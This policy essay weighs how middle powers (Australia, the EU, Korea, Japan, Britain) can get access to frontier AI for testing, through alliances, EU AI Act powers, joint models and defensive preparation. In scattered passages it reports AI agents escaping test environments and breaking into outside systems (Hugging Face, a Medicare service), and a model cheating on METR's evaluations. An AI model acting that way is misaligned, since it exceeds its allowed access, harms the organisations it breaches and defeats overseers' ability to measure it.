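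Much of the groundwork already exists. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that the five countries' security agencies jointly warned in June 2026 that frontier models could outpace current cybersecurity knowledge within months. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) provides for information sharing and joint research with AISI. Britain and Canada agreed in October to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The exception is New Zealand, which is outside the international network.

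Starting with open-weight models is sensible because testing them requires no company's permission. But Australia would learn nothing directly about unreleased American models from the joint tests. The benefit would have to come later, if useful work on Chinese models persuaded Washington and the laboratories to let Australians help test American ones. Merchant therefore wants both the technology deal and the memoranda with laboratories to include national-security evaluation as a joint commitment.

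### Whether a loyal ally can still disagree

The main objection is that a state that earns access through loyalty may be unable to contradict its supplier. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, warns that junior partners have few options if the larger power's priorities change, and may have to adopt standards that conflict with their own preferences. If Australian testers found weak safeguards in an American model while their government was negotiating for access to the next one, ministers would be tempted to withhold the finding, and the public would not know it existed.

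Merchant's plan suggests the reply that entanglement constrains both sides. An American company cannot easily withdraw scarce computing hardware once it is installed in Australia. A US government that has publicly called Australia a strategic partner would also suffer politically for cutting it off. A well-entangled ally should therefore be able to disagree without being cut off completely.

Events in 2026 give this reply some support. In September Trump rejected calls for more controls on AI while Albanese kept arguing for a coalition to strengthen human control, yet The New Daily's *Albanese meets Trump after President rejects AI call* (2026) reports that the two had a "warm and positive conversation" in New York. In November Australia announced a regulator and legally binding standards for every frontier company that wants to operate there, according to the Associated Press' *Australia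 to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists third-party evaluation of models and incident reporting among the proposed duties. AAP's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) describes Australia promoting its standards in Southeast Asia days later while helping the United States with AI supply chains. Britain regained its access in October, just as Narayan was preparing to say that the laboratories could not regulate themselves.

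But these were disagreements about policy, and the Australian duties were still proposals. An ally would test Washington's tolerance more if it published a damaging finding about a particular American model or fined its developer. A break would also hurt Australia more than the United States. Australia would lose the best models throughout its economy, while the United States would lose a supplier and some data-centre sites.

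Chatham House therefore recommends "informed dependence", in which the junior partner gets the conditions for suspension in writing and keeps enough technical staff to evaluate foreign systems itself. That is hard to reconcile with Merchant's advice that Australia's institute should do only national-security work and prioritise joint tests of adversaries' models. Such work may earn more goodwill from the US government. But Australia announced its new regulator because an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics service, and an institute that concentrated on Chinese models would have been poorly equipped to investigate.

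### States without the alliance

Merchant thinks Washington trusts Australia more deeply than any country outside the Five Eyes. If so, only Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Australia can offer classified testing on these terms, and New Zealand generates too little energy to offer large data centres as well. Japan and South Korea have security alliances and technology deals with the United States, so they can negotiate over much of what allies can offer besides classified testing.

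Some states have a strong asset but don't belong to the intelligence alliance. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, and it passes Merchant's three tests more clearly than anything Australia has. The United Arab Emirates used capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme, and gained access to advanced models. Such assets can secure computing power and the use of models, but not the clearances needed for classified testing.

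India has more American data-centre investment than Australia but no comparable alliance, so by Merchant's reasoning it would need a credible threat to withhold something. Kenya, like most countries, has neither Australia's intelligence ties nor an asset on that scale.

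## The case for legal powers and jointly built models

The arrangements Britain and Australia have negotiated so far depend on the other side's continued goodwill. Some governments and researchers conclude that a recipient state needs power of its own. A state with a large market can make outside scrutiny a legal condition of selling there. Alternatively, several states can pool money, chips and people to build a capable model themselves.

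The legal route has wide support, at least in public statements. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Among recipient states, the EU has gone furthest towards requiring such testing.

### What the Commission can demand

The EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It adds heavier duties for the most capable ones, which it calls models "with systemic risk". Their providers must assess the risks and reduce them. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, lists the main ones by article, and the fines come from a fourth:

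- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can run its own evaluations and require access to the model.
- Under Article 93, it can request corrective measures, up to taking a model off the EU market.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion.

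The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office can check whether a provider is complying with the Act if the information the Office got under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. The Digital Omnibus, a later package of amendments to the Act, left this article unchanged.

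*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the European Commission's powers in detail. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can require access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and can ask for all the access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers did. The laboratories refused Britain's request for weights in 2023, but the Commission can make the same request in a formal decision and fine a company that refuses.

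The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act.

### Questions so far, but apparently no tests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the questions covered how providers secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after launch.

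OpenAI and Anthropic attracted closer attention because of incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews (cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

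The Commission appears not to have used its power to evaluate a model. Uuk describes an open letter from three advocacy groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, that urges EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories would probably not ask for evaluations if the Commission had already begun one. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

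That capacity is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, who gave a slightly higher figure for the AI safety unit, more than 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. A team with the right to inspect a model's weights can do little with it unless it has the people and computers to study them.

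Martino Lena argues that even full access would leave the Office relying on the companies' own definitions. A developer decides what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and the law does not require it to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would show these choices without dictating them. It would also help other recipient states, because a reader in Nairobi or Ottawa could see that a developer had stopped testing after two days. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories, where they might see staff make these decisions.

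### Models that are not on sale in Europe

According to European Commission guidance, the Act's rules apply to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are located. A San Francisco company that sells its model in Paris is therefore covered.

Whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing is disputed. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. On that reading, the AI Office could examine a model before launch. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. The summer's incidents are the first test of this question,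 according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

The Commission's case is even weaker for a model that its developer never offers in the EU. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only, nothing in the market-based rules clearly entitled the Commission to test it. The Commission could still put pressure on Anthropic over the models it does sell in Europe, but that would be bargaining, much as Britain does. Outsiders can't easily tell which models are kept out of the EU. In September the Commission would not say which versions were available there, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

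Cornelißen also quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Recall is the Act's toughest sanction, but it is poorly suited to the cyber risks that worry governments most. It would protect Europeans from a model that misbehaves in their own systems, but it would not stop a criminal elsewhere from using that model against a European hospital, and it could prevent the hospital's defenders from using it.

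Companies could also respond to strict rules by keeping their best models out of Europe, but they would lose a valuable market. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Act's code of practice, which commits them to report cyber incidents and reassess risks after serious ones. Access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). A small country such as New Zealand could not count on this, because a company would lose little revenue by leaving. Even Europe's market might not secure access if Washington forbade what Brussels demanded. The company would then have to disobey one of them, and its offices, staff and computers are mostly in the United States.

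### The case for a multinational partnership

Brookings, a Washington research institute, concludes that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management". *Access is Not Safety* proposes building that capability jointly. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey wrote the paper in August 2026 for the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden.

The case for legal powers and jointly built models starts from two events. First, the US Commerce Department's order shut European organisations out of Anthropic's Project Glasswing ten days after it had opened to them on 2 June, which showed how dependent Europe was. Then, in July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Access to those models would not have made them safer, and it does not guarantee a good measurement either. METR, an independent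 evaluator, had reported in June that one of the OpenAI models cheated so much on its tests that METR could not reliably measure its abilities.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think a country like Sweden has two bad options. It can adopt foreign models and depend on the states that control them, or limit its use of AI and risk falling behind economically and militarily. They propose that mid-sized economies, which they call "AI bridge powers", pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. A few countries would start and others could join later. Sweden might contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while others might contribute more chips or specialised data.

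A customer of Anthropic or OpenAI gets a finished model and can decide only how to use it. Members of a partnership would also have a say in how their jointly built model was trained, who oversaw it and how fast development went. They could reward honesty and admissions of uncertainty in training, and take care not to reinforce bad behaviour that emerged. No foreign company could withdraw the model from them. They would presumably also see every test result, including unflattering ones a company might leave out of its published report.

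Members of a partnership would control the risks of the model they built, but most of the risks that worry them would still come from models built elsewhere. A carefully trained Swedish-Canadian model, for example, would not stop an OpenAI agent from breaking into a Swedish company. A new developer could also add to the competition that pushes companies to hurry. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not favour safety by default. It would let members pursue a different strategy from the companies, but they would still have to agree to do so.

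### Spreading a training run across sites

Until recently, a partnership of this kind would have needed a single site with huge numbers of chips and an enormous power supply, because chips that train a large model together normally have to exchange results constantly. No European site can provide that much power or is likely to soon. Distributed training allows data centres in different places to work on the same run. Typically, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the copies are combined, which requires much less traffic between sites. A group of countries could therefore use the chips and electricity it already has without first building one giant site.

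Distributed training doesn't create more chips, though. Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a substantial gap to remain through 2030. They also acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated the newer techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models. Even if European states coordinated perfectly, they would therefore start far behind, and they would have to stop using the chips they pooled for other things.

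An older proposal would instead bring allies into an American project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies that would carry out frontier training runs at secure facilities. Belfield expected such runs to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, and thought a joint project could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single company or country. This would be better for safety assessment, because allies would help build the models they worry about. But it needs Washington's consent, which seems unlikely after the September request over AISI's access.

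### South Korea's model and the value of a second supplier

South Korea has chosen a smaller, quicker project. SK Telecom, Samsung Electronics and the country's internet security agency had just gained access to Mythos when the June order cut them off, according to *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026). In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced plans for a domestic cybersecurity model by the end of the year. Developers would make it by training existing Korean models on security data, according to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026). This avoids most of the cost of a new frontier model, but the result is limited by the model it is built on. Analysts told Park that a Korean frontier model would need large advances in software, computing capacity and large-scale training.

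Korean experts don't think domestic models are enough on their own. Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, told Nam that replacing the leading global models would be extremely difficult. Lim wants the country to use its strength in chip manufacturing to remain a trusted partner with access, which is close to Merchant's advice for Australia. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI policy, wants South Korea to cooperate globally while building its own capabilities.

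The Brookings analysis is more modest than the Uppsala one. It recommends that "middle powers" such as Europe, Japan and South Korea preserve their choice of suppliers by buying from several, designing systems so that work can move between them, stockpiling advanced chips and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. Under what Brookings calls "modular sovereignty", countries would share what needs scale, including some training runs and testing, and keep control of their own applications. But Brookings doubts the commercial case for another general-purpose model, since Chinese open-weight models near the frontier cost very little to obtain. It would put most of the effort into AI for factories, power grids and hospitals, where customers care who controls the system.

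A second supplier is good protection against a decision by one company. If Anthropic withdraws a model, a government that has prepared can move its work to OpenAI. But a second American supplier offers little protection against the US government, whose September request covered both companies. To guard against US decisions, a state needs a model from outside the United States or one whose weights it already holds, and the strongest such models are currently mostly Chinese. Having several suppliers doesn't verify anyone's safety claims, but it lets a government make test results a condition of its contracts. The threat to buy elsewhere is credible as long as the alternative is nearly as good.

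### Cost, delay and disagreement

Brookings estimates that even a collective effort focused on industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. Five American companies are expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, much of it on AI infrastructure. The EU has offered up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven large computing centres, and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. It has also launched a competition for European frontier models, announced in October 2025 in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*.

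Money would not buy full independence either. Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still be subject to American export rules. Brookings says Washington might respond to a joint effort by tightening licence conditions on such chips or using security ties to discourage participation. It counters that American companies in turn depend on European lithography machines and Korean memory chips but, like Merchant, warns against threatening to withhold them.

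Delay would also hurt a partnership. If cyber capabilities keep doubling every four months, the rate AISI estimated, a model a year behind has missed three doublings. Governments would first have to negotiate who pays, who hosts the computers and who may see the weights, while the companies kept training. European states already compete over which country hosts the computing and whose national company leads. Members might also disagree about safety. If a test went badly, one government might want to stop the training run while another, having paid for it, wanted to continue.

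Supporters can reply that a partnership could be useful without catching up with the frontier, because it would give members a fallback and experience that makes the next attempt faster. This argument is persuasive for a modest project but less so for one that costs hundreds of billions, because members could download an open-weight model about half a year behind the frontier for almost nothing. A joint model would have to be better than the open-weight one, or more trustworthy because members knew exactly how it was trained.

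### What an older model can do

A model some months behind the frontier can be very useful for defence. It can search a hospital's software for flaws, and once the hospital fixes them, attackers with similar models can no longer use them. Many criminals will use similar models because those are the ones they can download. A government that holds the weights can run the model on classified systems, and no foreign order can switch it off. The government can also start work immediately, whereas the EU's cybersecurity agency waited months for Mythos 5 (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). Flaws that only a newer model can find will remain, but the defender will have far fewer of the others.

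The same model is much less useful for checking a claim about a frontier model. Suppose Anthropic reports that its newest model cannot take over a well-defended network. Testers in Seoul can establish that the Korean model cannot do it either, but they would learn nothing about Anthropic's model. To test the claim, they need access to Anthropic's model, preferably in a version without safeguards.

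Testers can use even an older model to expose a bad assessment. If a developer reported that its new model had failed a hacking test, and a weaker Korean model passed the same test, the testers would have good reason to suspect that the developer had done too little elicitation. They could also use the Korean model to practise and to find faults in their own test questions before a company gave them two weeks with its new model. People who have trained a large model know where problems tend to arise and which records to ask for. That experience would help the AI Office's 36 evaluators more than another legal power would, and gaining it costs far less than building a frontier model.

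## The case for preparing for AI's effects instead of testing frontier models

A small country may have only a few dozen people who understand advanced AI well. It can ask them to study American models that it has no power to change, or to help hospitals, banks and electricity companies cope with the effects of those models. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, would have them mostly do the second.

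Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that AI safety advocates outside the United States and China have spent too much effort trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. Most of his argument concerns laws and treaties, but it applies to testing too. If a government can't get a model changed or delayed, a finding about that model is useful only for preparing at home, and there may be cheaper ways to prepare.

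### Why Leicht thinks outsiders cannot steer development

Leicht's main example is the EU AI Act. He thinks well of the code of practice that implements its safety rules, but he doubts that the Commission will enforce those rules once they become a burden, because a company can then ask the US government to step in. He argues that European rules for American technology worked better when mid-level officials could negotiate them before most politicians took an interest. AI is now too prominent for that. The US government watches who regulates its companies, and European governments fear retaliation.

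Leicht is even more doubtful about treaties, because he sees no way a US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. He credits two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, with being honest about what real pressure would require. Their plan relies on middle powers threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He thinks it would be impossible to win support for such a plan, partly because each country would gain by abandoning it.

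Events in 2026 have not settled the matter. The Commission has mostly asked questions, so enforcement has not yet reached the point where Leicht expects it to give way. Britain won back AISI's access, but that didn't change how any company built its models.

### What he would have them do instead

Leicht expects misuse to hit middle powers early, because their people are rich enough to be worth attacking and their governments may be slow to put defences in place. Since these governments can't regulate the models, they would have little choice but to pay for defences once they understood the threat. He wants to speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before the capabilities they guard against, and he sees European rearmament as a good opportunity to fund them.

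Leicht's second concern is economic. If AI replaces American workers, Washington can tax the companies that profit and redistribute the money. A European government whose citizens lose their jobs to an American model has much less to tax. Leicht also fears that countries in this position might start conflicts, or use their place in the chip supply chain to halt AI development. A finance ministry would learn little about any of this from a safety evaluation, and more from figures on which firms use the models and for what.

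Countries also need to buy frontier AI reliably, partly because attackers will use models close to the best available. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, separates three risks for the importer:

- The supplier raises prices or sells a weaker version. A buyer that can easily switch suppliers has a good defence.
- The supplier restricts deliveries, because computing power is short or other customers matter more to it. Buying from data centres in several countries helps, and so does having some at home.
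- The supplier cuts the buyer off. Leicht thinks full protection would be ruinously expensive. He would secure the most sensitive uses with special data centres and contracts, and perhaps keep a weaker developer such as Mistral as a joint European fallback.

### What changed in Leicht's view of a joint model

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht called it a mistake for middle powers to build their own frontier models. They would waste time and money on a low-margin business in which the winner takes nearly everything, while American data centres kept growing faster than theirs.

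He seemed to take a different view in an interview recorded on 19 June 2026, while the US order against foreign access to Fable 5 was in force. He estimated that an allied frontier project would cost about $500 billion over four years, and thought the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford it together. He said there was no other way for a country to be certain of its position.

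His answers in the interview were more hesitant than its published introduction, which presents him as wanting middle powers to build such a model. He doubted that any treasury would pay for a project with no clear business case, and he expected Washington to resist selling the roughly three million advanced chips the project would need. He still preferred that allies import American models and make themselves useful to the American supply chain. He now said they should seek guarantees of access in data-centre contracts with the companies, because technology deals with Washington are too easily derailed.

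So Leicht came to see a joint model as the only complete insurance, though he doubted that anyone would build one. This departs from his earlier essay less than it seems to, because that essay allowed that middle powers might one day influence AI development again if they first became strong. A frontier model of their own would be one way to become strong.

### The information a defender needs

Most of this domestic work requires much less information than a safety evaluation does. For example, when an AI model finds a software flaw that attackers can exploit, the model's operator would normally tell the software's maker privately, and the maker would write a patch. Customers remain exposed until they install the patch, but a hospital that hears about the flaw early can disconnect the affected machine or switch off the faulty feature in the meantime. The hospital can do this without the model's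 test scores or access to the model, as long as it knows the product, the version, how serious the flaw is and what to do.

Incident reports are useful in the same way. If an AI agent breaks into a real system, other operators want to know how it got in and what traces it left. The report has to arrive promptly, and it did not when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare service.

The United States is building a channel of this kind for itself. In July 2026 the White House announced a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services to Americans would share vulnerabilities found by AI and coordinate their responses, according to Carrier Management (2026). Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government had oversold its coordination programme, Gold Eagle, but that the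 programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be valuable if models find flaws faster than people can fix them.

Speed matters to the companies as well. In August more than 100 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a surge in cyber defence during what they called a narrow "defenders' window" (Otto, 2026: *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*).

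### Japan's request for early vulnerability data

On 18 May 2026, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office and other agencies warned infrastructure operators to prepare for faster, larger attacks and a rush of newly discovered flaws. Their notice, *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026), cited Anthropic's public announcement of Mythos Preview. The government also published a wider plan, Project YATA-Shield. According to a health ministry summary, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, the plan drew on British and American warnings and aimed for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and large technology companies.

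In the autumn, intruders stole data from dozens of Japanese companies and government agencies. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered an emergency plan on 26 October, and ministers approved it on 6 November. Shortly before the approval, iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reported that the government would approach US AI companies. According to a Chinese wire report, 东方财富网's *因风险不断上升 日本据悉希望美国科技公司共享未公开的软件漏洞* (2026), the government wanted these companies to share software flaws that were not yet public.

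The approved plan provides 10 billion yen (about $63 million). ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) describes a "top gun" team of experts who will use AI to find weaknesses and cooperate with AI developers in friendly countries. According to *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身* (2026), by the Japanese technology blogger Jxck, 4.1 billion yen goes to police equipment, 3.8 billion to the Digital Agency's own systems, and 2 billion to AI-assisted checks of important government systems.

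Google Cloud has offered Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators early access to a cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 and to CodeMender, a tool that helps repair code, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*. A Japanese bank can use these tools to look for flaws in code it can examine. But the bank also runs foreign software whose code it may never see, and it would still depend on others to warn it about flaws in that software.

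The plan also contains an admission that basic security measures had been inadequate in many of the recent breaches, according to *Japan Adopts Emergency Cybersecurity Package amid Data Breaches* (2026). Jxck also points to design mistakes and outdated software. This supports Leicht's priorities, since evaluating a frontier model would have done little for a company that had neglected its updates. But early vulnerability data would not have helped it much either. Japan may gain more from getting ordinary patches installed than from hearing about flaws a week sooner.

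### What AISI could do besides early testing

Britain already has a strong testing institute, AISI, so it has to decide what else the institute's testers should do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) addressed this question in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, after AISI temporarily lost its early access in September. They want AISI to be valuable even when a company or Washington refuses it access, though they don't propose abandoning tests before release.

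One proposal is to support Britain's assurance firms, which check AI systems for other organisations. AISI would develop its Inspect software into an industry standard and help define what a firm must be able to do before it assesses AI in critical infrastructure, such as a power station. The national accreditation service would certify the firms that qualify. Ministers would have to widen AISI's remit, because it is currently a security research body.

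Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government calculation that, with suitable policies, these firms could bring in almost £20 billion a year by 2030. But the document they cite, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, projects just over £18.8 billion by 2035, if barriers to AI adoption are dealt with.

They also want AISI to research verification, meaning methods for checking what others are doing with AI without taking their word for it. A related problem is how to identify an AI agent and trace its actions. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* suggests that AISI join existing projects before starting its own. Its author, tomsmilton, runs a verification company in Sheffield and discloses this interest.

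AISI's standing comes partly from having evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. If it permanently lost early access, its methods might slowly fall behind. But an electricity company buys models that are already on sale, and AISI could examine those as a customer. Losing early access would therefore reduce AISI's ability to provide assurance much less than its ability to give advance warning.

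### Whether a state can prepare without the test results

A government that can't control how frontier AI develops still needs to know what models will soon be able to do, because the best use of its next million depends on it, whether that is hospital backups, fraud controls at banks or screening of DNA orders. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that most decision-makers without access to the strongest models lack the data, tools or contacts to prepare for the next crisis.

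Leicht's side can reply that a warning is often enough. Japan's May notice gave operators sensible advice without any test data of its own. Chatham House also wants the Network to share information about threats and support cross-border response teams, neither of which requires every member to have a copy of Mythos.

This reply is more convincing for software than for defences that take years to build. A software patch works whether a person or a model found the flaw, and good backups help against many kinds of attack. No equivalent fix exists for a new pathogen. Before a health ministry spent billions on vaccines and laboratories, it would want to know how much the model helped amateurs and how certain the testers were. The host could share both without revealing anything dangerous. With only a warning, the ministry couldn't judge whether the spending was justified, and after two false alarms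 it might ignore the next warning.

### What the state still takes on trust

A vulnerability notice is easier to check than a safety assessment. Japanese engineers can often look for the flaw in their own copy of the software and confirm that the patch fixes it. But they can't check whether they have received every notice they should. A company might hold one back because no patch exists yet. US intelligence agencies also have reason to keep some flaws secret, because they use them to break into foreign computers.

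A state that uses AI for defence must also trust the AI. Japan's plan gives a role to its AI safety institute. Jxck reads this as an answer to critics who might ask what happens if a model takes over the government systems it was scanning. So even a government that follows Leicht's advice still needs to test the models it lets into its own networks.

A state that prepared for AI's effects instead of testing models would also rely on the companies and the host state to notice when a model is too dangerous to release. Leicht could answer that a middle power couldn't have stopped the release anyway, and for most countries he would be right. That answer is weaker for Britain. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, which gave developers the chance to fix them before the public or criminals could use the models.

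## Can a promise of access be relied on?

AISI can find such vulnerabilities only while companies give it models early. They have no obligation to do so, and the US government has published no promise to stay out of the arrangement. A promise that courts won't enforce lasts only while both sides prefer to keep it, and AISI has far more at stake here than the other side.

### Why the host has less to lose

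Game theorists study such promises as repeated games, in which two partners repeatedly face the same choice. Suppose the choice comes up each time a company is about to release a frontier model. The host can give or withhold early access, and the recipient can share or withhold something useful to the host, such as test results or specialist knowledge. Each partner gains b when the other cooperates and loses c when it cooperates itself. For the host, c includes the risk of a leak, the company's staff time and the chance that the recipient will use a finding against an American product.

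While both partners cooperate, each gains b − c per release. A partner that takes the other's help and gives nothing back gains the full b, but only once if the other then ends the exchange for good. Cheating therefore tempts a partner that cares little about later releases. Let w be the weight a partner puts on the next release relative to the present one. If w is 0.8, the next release counts for 80% as much as this one, and the one after that for 64%. Cooperating for ever is worth (b − c)/(1 − w), while cheating is worth b. Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when w is c/b or higher.

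The values below are invented, but they show how lopsided the exchange can be.

| Partner and situation | Gain (b) | Cost (c) | Lowest weight that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Host | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Host, with a more useful recipient | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Host, with a recipient that guards secrets better | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Host, after a lasting rise in the cost of sharing | 2 | 2.5 | None |

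The recipient will cooperate even if it cares little about the future. The host's benefit is only slightly greater than its cost, so it will cooperate only if it cares a good deal about later releases. If its cost rises above 2 and stays there, the host loses at every release, so no amount of patience makes sharing worthwhile.

The formula assumes that a cheated partner will stop cooperating, but a recipient probably wouldn't. The recipient loses 9 from each release without the exchange, while the host loses only 0.5. Even if the host's weight is 0.9, the recipient would have to stay away for four releases before the host lost more than the 1.5 it saved by withholding once. The host can guess that the recipient will return sooner. Hosts would therefore probably suspend sharing now and then, and recipients would complain but keep cooperating.

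A brief alarm can also lead the host to suspend access even when the exchange is well worth having. Suppose the host's cost jumps to 2.5 for one unusually dangerous model and then returns to 1.5. With a weight of 0.8, future cooperation is worth only 2 to the host today, so it would withhold the model even if it expected the recipient to leave for good. A written promise would prevent this if the host would lose more than 0.5 by breaking it, perhaps through embarrassment or reduced trust among other allies.

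In practice, the company has its own interests, and the host may bargain over access, trade and military bases all at once. That can protect a recipient whose bases the host needs, but a dispute over another issue can also interrupt access.

### Four times Washington stopped sharing

The most complete break concerned nuclear weapons. British scientists had worked on the American atomic bomb, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the collaboration would continue after the war "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". In August 1946, President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which barred American officials from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. Congress wanted to protect what it took to be an American monopoly, and news of Soviet spying on the wartime project had strengthened that wish. Roosevelt and Churchill had kept their agreement secret, so most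 legislators didn't know they were breaking it. Senator Brien McMahon later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed the act if it had seen the agreement.

Full sharing took twelve years to return. In 1948 Britain gave up its wartime right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, along with part of its claim on uranium ore, in return for a limited exchange of information. It also built its own weapons, testing an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made Washington keener to pool scientific work. In July 1958 Congress allowed the sharing of weapon designs with an ally that had "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement. Only Britain met the condition. In the terms of the game, Britain now had more to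 offer, and Washington gave away less by sharing information that Britain had largely worked out for itself.

Yet the two countries' codebreakers cooperated throughout. They had signed the UKUSA agreement in March 1946, five months before the McMahon Act. Britain had listening stations and skilled staff that the Americans wanted, while many Americans thought they had little to learn from Britain about atomic bombs.

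The 1973 cut was much shorter. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, was angry that Edward Heath's government wanted European countries to agree a common position before discussing transatlantic relations with Washington. In August he ordered a halt to some of the intelligence going to Britain. Accounts differ on how much stopped and for how long, and some describe another interruption during the Arab-Israeli war in October. The cut seems to have lasted weeks at most. Britain made no public concession, and the two countries' signals agencies worked together too closely for anyone to separate them quickly.

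New Zealand waited much longer. In February 1985 its government refused a visit by an American destroyer because the US Navy would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. To discourage other allies from doing the same, Washington cut off much of the intelligence it had supplied, ended joint exercises and, in 1986, suspended its security guarantee. But New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes signals network and went on collecting communications in the South Pacific. Full intelligence cooperation returned in August 2009, according to a leaked American diplomatic cable, after New Zealand troops had served in Afghanistan. New Zealand has kept its ban on nuclear-armed ships, so the sharing resumed because Washington had come to object to the ban less.

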